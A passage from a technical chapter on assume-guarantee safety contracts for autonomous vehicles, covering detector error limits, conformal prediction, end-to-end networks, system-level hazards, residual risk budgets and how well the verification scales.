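A model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths on which the car behaves correctly. The chapter finds that a detector tuned to miss as few pedestrians as possible does not always give the safest system. Missing fewer pedestrians means more false reports, and a car that stops for a pedestrian who isn't there also violates the requirement.

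An ordinary confusion matrix counts all mistakes equally. The chapter therefore also proposes tables whose entries are based on the planner's logic. In the crosswalk example, confusing an object with an empty crosswalk is harmless because the car should drive on in both cases.

The method assumes that the surroundings do not change and that the car knows exactly where objects are. It also draws a new, independent error at every step. For the hypothetical detector described earlier, which never detects one out of every million stopped cars, using a single average miss rate would make the hazardous pattern appear about 300,000 times rarer than it is.

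Păsăreanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* applies the same kind of chain to TaxiNet and adds a check on each image. The check uses rules based on the network's internal activity to flag images that the network is likely to get wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 82% passed. The model uses separate error rates for the images that passed, and the system aborts after a set number of failed checks, for example by handing control to the pilot. Păsăreanu also calculates a confidence interval for the probability that the aircraft stays safe. If the images are not representative, the analysis still covers an average case, in which the system should at least be safe.

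### Temporal logic supported by tests and proofs

Contracts in temporal logic can describe timing directly. For a tracker that can follow a car through nine missed frames, the detector's guarantee could be "whenever a stopped car is ahead, the detector reports it in this frame or in one of the next nine". If the detector meets this guarantee, the tracker never loses the car once it has started tracking it, and engineers can prove this without examining the network.

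ScenicProver, the 2025 framework mentioned earlier, uses contracts of this kind and accepts different kinds of evidence for different components. Engineers can prove properties of conventional software in the proof assistant Lean, test neural networks in simulation, and import guarantees from a manufacturer. The framework combines the results and records which evidence supports each part of the final claim.

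Its case study is an automatic emergency braking system that combines several sensors. The researchers relied on manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and laser sensors and focused their tests on conditions that these guarantees left uncertain. With the same amount of computation, this gave a stronger probabilistic guarantee than testing the whole system at once.

A simple calculation shows why this can help. Suppose the budget allows 3,000 simulated drives and none of them fails. If the drives cover all conditions, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of drives fail. Now suppose a manufacturer guarantees a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁵ in clear weather, which accounts for 90% of drives. The engineers can then run all 3,000 tests in the remaining conditions, and the overall bound becomes

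0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

about nine times lower. But the 95% confidence now covers only the tests. If the manufacturer's figure is wrong, the proofs in the rest of the argument cannot correct it.

### Bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. Engineers can use it to set the numbers in a contract without knowing how the errors are distributed.

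Suppose a supplier records n approaches to a stopped car and gives each a score, such as the number of missed frames. The supplier sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the kth as a bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The probability that the next approach's score is no higher than this bound is at least 1 − α. With 999 approaches and α = 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest score.

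The proof requires only that the new approach and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Each score covers a whole approach, so misses within an approach may depend on each other in any way. The earlier calculation of the pattern rate was unreliable because it assumed that frames were independent, and this proof does not need that assumption.

The method still needs a very large sample to demonstrate a very small error rate. The position k can't be higher than n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For the small-city car's limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, this means about 800 million approaches. A direct test needs three times as many, but it gives 95% confidence that the particular detector tested meets the limit. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the samples the supplier might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a bound that the detector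 exceeds more often than α.

Exchangeability also fails when conditions change. A new planner or a snowy winter can produce approaches unlike the recorded ones, and the bound then no longer applies.

### The contracts applied to a stopped car

The table uses the small-city car, whose tracker has already detected the stopped car and keeps tracking it through nine consecutive missed detections. After that, five more frames without the obstacle can lead to a crash.

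| Form of contract | What it limits | Does it capture timing? | Guarantee | Knowledge of the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Fewer than five frames per approach that the tracker cannot bridge | Yes, including the length of each run | Absolute if the detector obeys | Needed for testing; a monitor has to manage without it |
| Perception contract | No miss within 22.7 metres of the stopped car | No, it judges each frame separately | Absolute if the detector obeys | True distance in every frame |
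| Detection rate | At least 96.9% of frames with a detection | No, it assumes independent errors | Statistical | Labels in the test data |
| Temporal logic | No run of ten or more misses | Yes | Proof for the tracker and planner, statistics for the detector | Labels in the test data |

The automaton needs 50 states, one for each combination of the length of the current run of misses (0 to 9) and the number of unbridged frames so far (0 to 4). It accepts a detector that misses every other frame. An automaton that also tracked the car's speed and distance would accept more detectors, since early interruptions do less damage.

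A suitable invariant for the perception contract is that the car can still stop under its full braking of 2.86 m/s². The car needs 21.6 metres to stop from 40 km/h and travels 1.1 metres in one frame, so a miss cannot break the invariant at distances beyond 22.7 metres. At shorter distances, the contract must cover the worst case, in which the car is moving at the highest speed from which it can still stop and the tracker has already bridged nine misses. One more miss would then break the invariant, although a car that had braked normally would have plenty of distance left. Engineers could relax the contract by making it depend on the car's speed and the tracker's state.

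The detection rate comes from the earlier limit of 3.1% misses per frame. Calculating that limit from the crash budget was also a kind of division, because it removed what the rest of the car contributes and left a requirement for the detector.

A monitor in the moving car cannot tell from the detector's reports alone whether the road is empty or the detector has missed a vehicle. The monitor for the aircraft does not have this problem, because the aircraft is always somewhere on the taxiway, whereas the report "no obstacle" is correct on most roads. To be safe, a contract that mentions only the detector's reports would have to require the car to stop on every empty road. Such a contract becomes useful once the detector has reported an obstacle, because a stopped vehicle should not disappear from the reports a moment later. Even then, the monitor would raise a false alarm whenever the vehicle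 ahead drives off.

A real detector will sometimes break any of these contracts, so the safety case still has to limit how often this happens. Engineers can use the automaton to define the hazardous error pattern, then limit how often that pattern occurs. Unlike the plain count, this would not reject detectors for scattered misses, but it would not make persistent misses any rarer.

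## Which systems and hazards escape this kind of contract?

The contracts for the stopped car all refer to something a person can check, such as a missed vehicle or an estimated distance. A car that relies mainly on neural networks may have no such quantity between the camera image and the brake command. Even when a person can interpret the components' outputs, a crash can happen with every component meeting its contract, because the components interact badly or because a contract omits something important.

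### When the parts exchange numbers without a meaning

In a modular system, the detector sends statements such as "object ahead at 40 metres" to conventional software, which acts on them. An end-to-end system learns the whole path from sensor data to driving commands. It may consist of several networks, but these exchange latent representations, which are lists of numbers whose role is learned in training and which have no specified meaning.

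Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that their reasoning about assumptions and guarantees does not apply to systems made up mainly of neural networks. They also exclude recent designs that aim to be modular, because some or all of their interfaces are latent. An engineer cannot write "at most 18 misses" for such an interface, since nothing there counts as a miss. A decoder can translate some of the numbers that pass through it into objects and distances, but the rest still influence how the car drives.

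The problem can be written as an inequality. Let H be the hazardous error pattern for the decoded objects. Then

P(collision) ≤ P(the decoded errors fall in H) + P(collision with decoded errors outside H).

If a conventional planner receives only the decoded objects, the backward analysis shows that missed detections outside H cannot cause a collision, so the last term is zero for this hazard. If a network plans from the latent numbers instead, the last term could have any value. The decoder might report the stopped car in every frame while the planning network, which does not use these reports, keeps driving. Developers can then measure the last term only by testing the whole system, which again takes 2.4 billion approaches without a failure for the small-city limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per approach.

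One part of the method, the analysis of the car's behaviour, still works for any architecture because it needs only a model of the car's motion and the intended driving rules. Engineers could treat the whole neural system as one component and limit how often it fails to brake for 19 or more of the 150 time steps, provided it brakes as intended in the others.

A contract for a network that controls the brakes is much less convenient than one for a detector. Developers can test a retrained detector by replaying recorded approaches to a stopped car and counting the misses. Recordings are of little use for testing the braking network, because each of its commands changes the images that follow. When the network fails to brake, developers also cannot tell from the contract whether it missed the car or misjudged the distance.

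### Restoring a readable boundary

Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider their analysis applicable to systems that combine neural networks with conventional algorithms and can be trained as a whole. The planner's formula a = v² / (2(d − 5)) would suit such a system, because a training program can calculate how a small change in the distance d changes the braking. However, joint training may lead to reported distances that make the car brake smoothly but are incorrect, so developers have to compare the reported distances with the true ones again afterwards.

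Designers can also build the system so that the planner receives only readable outputs. Goyal and colleagues could write separate contracts for perception and control because InterFuser, the agent in their simulated highway drives, outputs the positions of other cars. But a list of positions and speeds leaves out details such as a police officer's hand signal, and a planner that receives only the list cannot react to them.

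An independent safety layer leaves the neural system unchanged and adds a conventional program with its own detector. Suppose this program brakes at the full 8 m/s² as soon as the planner's formula gives 6 m/s² or more. A car travelling at a steady 15 m/s reaches this point 23.75 metres from the stopped car and must start braking by 14.06 metres to avoid hitting it, which leaves 0.65 seconds. At ten frames a second, the layer's detector can miss five frames in a row from this point without causing a crash, but missing six may cause one, depending on when the first frame arrives.

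The simplified model tolerated 18 misses because its planner started braking at 117.5 metres. The layer tolerates fewer, but misses before the last 24 metres no longer matter. The layer also protects if the neural system never brakes, so engineers need no evidence about the network for this hazard unless they want to count the network's own braking as additional protection. In that case, they must show how often the layer and the network fail together.

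The layer protects only against hazards it has a rule for. If it can only brake, it cannot keep the network from steering into the oncoming lane. Its false alarms also make the vehicle brake hard in front of following traffic, so they need their own limit.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that all meet their specifications. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, so making each part more reliable does not necessarily make the system safe. Her argument is a serious objection to any method that sets a limit for each component and then adds up the limits.

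In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate also call a hazard an irreducibly system-level concept. They warn that engineers who analyse separate contracts for a car's speed control and stability control could overlook how the two interact on a slippery road.

For example, suppose speed control is set to 15 m/s and accelerates the car at 1 m/s² whenever it is slower. Stability control brakes the wheels when the car starts to slide and releases them when the tyres grip again. The car enters a bend with a radius of 72 metres, where at speed v it needs a sideways acceleration of v²/72 to stay in its lane. At 15 m/s this is 3.1 m/s², which the tyres can provide on a dry road. On snow they may provide only 2 m/s², which is enough only up to 12 m/s.

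The car starts to slide, and stability control slows it to 11 m/s. The tyres grip again, so stability control releases the brakes. Speed control then accelerates towards 15 m/s, and after one second the car is back at the limit of 12 m/s, still in the bend. It can slide out of its lane even though no sensor has given a wrong reading and both programs have met their contracts.

The backward analysis can find this problem because it starts from the crash. An engineer who tried to prove that the car stays in its lane would fail, because speed control guarantees a return to 15 m/s. Graydon and Bate describe how such a discovery could lead to a new requirement that restricts speed control while stability control intervenes. Here, the restriction would have to last until the end of the bend, because speed control causes the second slide after the intervention ends.

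The engineer finds the interaction only if the model includes both programs as well as the bend and the snow. The safety case template of Czarnecki and Kuwajima makes it easy to leave one of these out. It assumes that the safety-relevant failures of the vehicle's systems are mutually exclusive and gives each system a share of the permitted rate of hazardous behaviour, but no share covers a crash in which no system fails.

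But the template also requires engineers to show, for each scenario, that a crash cannot happen without the hazardous behaviour pattern. One simulated crash in which the car behaved as designed would refute this claim. Besides looking for deviations from the specified behaviour, engineers using the method analyse whether that behaviour is itself safe. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against contracts that each team writes for its own component. Contracts derived from the harm can account for the interactions that the model includes.

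Goyal and colleagues' simulated highway drives provide little evidence on how common such crashes are. Nearly all the crashes in the simulations involved a broken contract, but the contracts covered only perception and braking in one traffic situation, so a conflict like the one on the snowy bend could not have appeared in the study.

Engineers can use Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for interactions directly. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, analysts model the controllers, sensors, actuators, human operators and surroundings, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and derive constraints to prevent them. For the snowy bend, one potentially unsafe action would be "speed control accelerates before the end of a slippery bend". Engineers could then use the backward analysis to work out how often the car can be allowed to do this.

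### Components that nobody examines

A contract can also miss a component error because a safety rating has marked the component as unimportant. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed a hands-off motorway feature. If the car mistakes a neighbouring road for the motorway, it may leave its lane and hit another vehicle or an object, yet under ISO 26262 this hazard is rated QM, which requires no special safety measures.

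The rating combines three classes of severity, four of exposure and three of controllability. Of the 36 combinations, 18 result in QM (quality management). ISO 21448 calls for further analysis whenever a hazard can cause injuries and people cannot generally control it, which is true of all 18.

The motorway hazard is rated QM because it falls into the middle class for severity and controllability and the second-lowest for exposure. The rating would rise to ASIL A, the lowest of the four levels that do require safety measures, if cars met such neighbouring roads often enough to raise the exposure by one class, or if drivers were one class less able to intervene. Abbaspour and colleagues doubt that drivers can always intervene here, since drivers may not know in which conditions the feature is safe.

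The case is an analysis on paper, and the researchers assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. It differs from the accidents Leveson describes because a component does make an error, by reporting a motorway where there is none. An error limit could cover this if engineers chose which components need a contract by tracing backwards from hazards instead of relying on the ISO 26262 rating.

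### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Graydon and Bate call the safety contracts of a component built for unknown future systems "guesses about what might be required". Their example is a program that estimates how much fuel a heavy road vehicle has left. The program has neither mass nor energy and cannot hurt anyone by itself. But if it misleads the driver, the vehicle may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable when the engine stops. The program's developers cannot find this hazard by studying its inputs and outputs.

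A contract's assumptions can also be incomplete, because no one can prove that a formal model does not oversimplify the real world, and developers cannot reliably list everything their software depends on. Graydon and Bate point out that overlooked assumptions have caused accidents. They conclude that integrators must not treat a component as safe merely because its stated assumptions hold, and criticise methods that treat the list of assumptions as complete.

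The example contract for the small-city detector has a gap of this kind. It assumes that the brakes can deliver 2.86 m/s² but does not mention hills. Suppose the engineers measured this figure on a level road. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration to about 2.37 m/s². The stopping distance at 40 km/h then rises from 21.6 to 26 metres. The extra 4.4 metres exceed the 4 metres that the car normally leaves behind an obstacle. The car could therefore hit the stopped vehicle after an interruption that would have been harmless on level ground, even if the detector satisfied every line of the contract.

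Adding more assumptions helps only up to a point. One of Graydon and Bate's example contracts guarantees that a small program finishes within one millisecond. Its assumptions specify the compiler and its settings, the chip and its clock rate, and rule out interruptions and the use of fast temporary memory. Graydon and Bate still mark the guarantee as "informative only", because too many other factors affect the running time. An integrator should likewise treat a detector's rate of ten frames a second as informative only and measure it again on the car's own computer.

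Graydon and Bate therefore propose three conditions for reusing a component's safety evidence:

- the safety requirement that the supplier assumed covers the one that the integrator actually needs;
- the documented assumptions hold;
- safety analysts who examine the particular system find nothing else that undermines the evidence.

The first two conditions can be checked against documents, but the third requires a search that can never be shown to be complete. The search would probably reveal the missing slope, because engineers who fit a detector to a particular car know that the car will drive downhill. Contracts make this search easier by showing what the supplier considered, but the integrator still has to do it.

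### Guarantees that describe the wrong thing

A contract can also fail when all its assumptions are true, because the specified behaviour differs from what people intended. ISO 21448 classes this as an insufficiency of specification. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead of a car, with pipes extending 6 metres beyond its rear. The people who labelled the test data marked the rear of the lorry. The detector correctly reports the distance to that point in every frame, the planner brakes to stop the car 5 metres behind the lorry, and the car hits the pipes.

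The mistake is in the definition of a correct answer, so more test data with the same labels would only strengthen the evidence that the detector meets its contract. Engineers instead have to compare the contract with what a careful driver would do. This comparison is harder for prediction and planning, where people have to judge which futures are plausible and which plans are good.

### What the residual can cover

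A risk budget reserves a residual r for hazards that nobody listed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a residual for overlooked scenarios and say that a practical application would need another for overlooked behaviours within each scenario. Their template also assumes that the car stays within its operational design domain, so a complete safety case must separately cover what happens when it leaves.

The residual can cover an unknown scenario if there is evidence of how rare unknown scenarios are. That evidence can come from a crash catalogue, as described earlier, or from fleet recordings. With recordings, engineers can use a method that goes back to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It estimates the probability that the next event is of a new kind as roughly the share of past events whose kind has occurred exactly once. For example, if engineers sort 10,000 emergency stops into kinds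 and 50 are the only one of their kind, the next emergency stop has about a 0.5% chance of being a new kind.

This estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the events, and it holds only while the roads, traffic and software stay much the same. It also does not show how many of the new events will end in a crash.

Reserving part of the budget for unknown hazards does not prove that they fit within that part. If the residual is 0.6% of the invented budget of 10⁻⁷ crashes an hour, based on the share of crashes missing from the catalogue, unlisted hazards may cause 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ crashes an hour. By the rule of three, confirming this on the road would take five billion hours without such a crash, about 170 times as long as confirming the entire budget. A larger residual would be easier to confirm but would leave less of the budget for known hazards.

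The residual cannot compensate for mistakes in the listed hazards. A crash on the downhill slope belongs to the listed scenario "approach to a stopped car", so the share for that scenario is too small. Suppose 1% of approaches are on such slopes, and one in 1,000 of these ends in a crash that the analysis overlooked. At 80 approaches an hour, the overlooked crashes add 8 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, 8,000 times the entire budget.

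### Does dividing the system save work?

If four components have 100 states each, the whole system can have up to 100 million combined states, while the components separately have only 400. Assume-guarantee reasoning is meant to avoid searching the combined states by checking each component separately. But checking one component requires an assumption about the others. If that assumption is as complicated as the components it replaces, the check takes as much computation as checking the whole system.

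Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the approach on large verification problems. They found that it offered no instant solutions and that its success depended critically on building suitable simplified versions of the components.

Ten years later, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tested the savings in *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), using two verification programs and a method that generates the assumptions automatically. They tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, and enlarged the systems by adding more copies of the same task. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than a check of the whole in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh's doctoral thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, presents the learning algorithm and reports the same result.

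The researchers called their results discouraging. The study included every possible division into two parts, so an engineer could not have done better by choosing a different one. It did not include divisions into three or more parts.

In the same year, *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008), which Cobleigh also co-wrote, reported case studies in which checking with learned assumptions scaled significantly better than checking the whole system. The two findings are compatible because a method can work very well on selected systems and still rarely help in general.

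Later research has concentrated on choosing the parts well. In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) checked a protocol that several computers use to agree on whether to complete a database transaction. With nine computers, a standard checking program took nearly ten minutes and generated more than 10 million states. With ten, it had not finished after an hour and more than 48 million states. After they divided the protocol into four components, the check with ten computers took 1 minute and 32 seconds and needed at most 261,002 states.

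Dardik and colleagues warn that checking the components can also be slower than checking the whole system. Their program therefore combines small components into larger ones, tries several promising combinations in parallel and uses the first that succeeds. They describe its performance across a set of test protocols as competitive with the standard program's, a more modest claim than the single example suggests.

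*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) examines whether agents, such as robots in a factory, can achieve a goal by their own choices. Dividing the problem into parts made it possible to verify noticeably more complex systems and often gave a definite answer where an approximate check of the whole system had been inconclusive.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* applies the idea to invariants. An invariant for a whole system can be very complicated because it has to remain true after every possible step of every component. The researchers instead look for a simpler invariant for each component and combine these into one for the whole system. This gave them a semi-automatic proof, which still required human work, for an industrial database protocol from MongoDB. They report that no existing fully automatic method could handle this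 protocol.

These studies measure how long a computer takes to check a finite model. Checking time matters for the automaton contracts, and Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states can also explode in their method for the taxiing aircraft. For a car with a neural network, though, most of the work is likely to be in building the models and collecting test data.

Graydon and Bate note that, in safety-critical systems, producing and checking the evidence for certification costs far more than writing the software. The main saving would therefore come from reusing evidence. If deriving a contract costs D, and approving each new version of the detector costs t with the contract and T without it, the contract pays for itself after D / (T − t) versions. A detector that developers retrain every month could reach this point quickly, but one they rarely change might never reach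 it.

The saving can be smaller because the models need maintenance and much of the evidence depends on the particular system. If developers compile a program for a different chip, for example, they have to repeat its tests even though the source code is the same. Czarnecki and Kuwajima expect that complex behaviour by other road users, and emergency manoeuvres at the limits of the car's handling, will often be too hard to describe with a formula. Engineers then have to rely more on expensive simulations.

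### When the parts exchange free text

The problem of unreadable interfaces takes a different form in systems built from several language models. People can read the text that one model passes to another, but its effect depends on how the receiving model interprets it. Suppose one model summarises inspection reports on automated cars, and a second uses the summaries to decide which cars may return to the road. The hazard is a car with defective brakes in traffic, so the dangerous error is a summary that leads the second model to release such a car. The second model might respond to "brakes slightly soft" by keeping the car off the road, but after an update it might release the car on the same summary.

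A form with fixed entries would restore the boundary. The first model would have to enter "defect", "no defect" or "unclear" for the brakes, and a conventional program would release the car only if the entry was "no defect". Suppose 2% of the inspected cars have defective brakes, and the system may release one such car in 100,000 inspections. The error limit follows from the same arithmetic as for the detector:

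10⁻⁵ / 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

The model may therefore enter "no defect" for at most one in 2,000 cars with defective brakes. By the rule of three, confirming this with 95% confidence would take 6,000 independent reports on such cars with no such error. Thousands of reports from one workshop would not be enough, because the model might misread an expression that only other workshops use.

An average quality score for the summaries would count a wrong date and a missing brake defect as equal mistakes, so it would not be an error limit. A rule that blocks certain actions would be one only if someone also stated how often it may fail. The form has the same drawback as a planner that receives only a list of objects, because an inspector's warning about a loose steering wheel is lost if the form has no entry for it.
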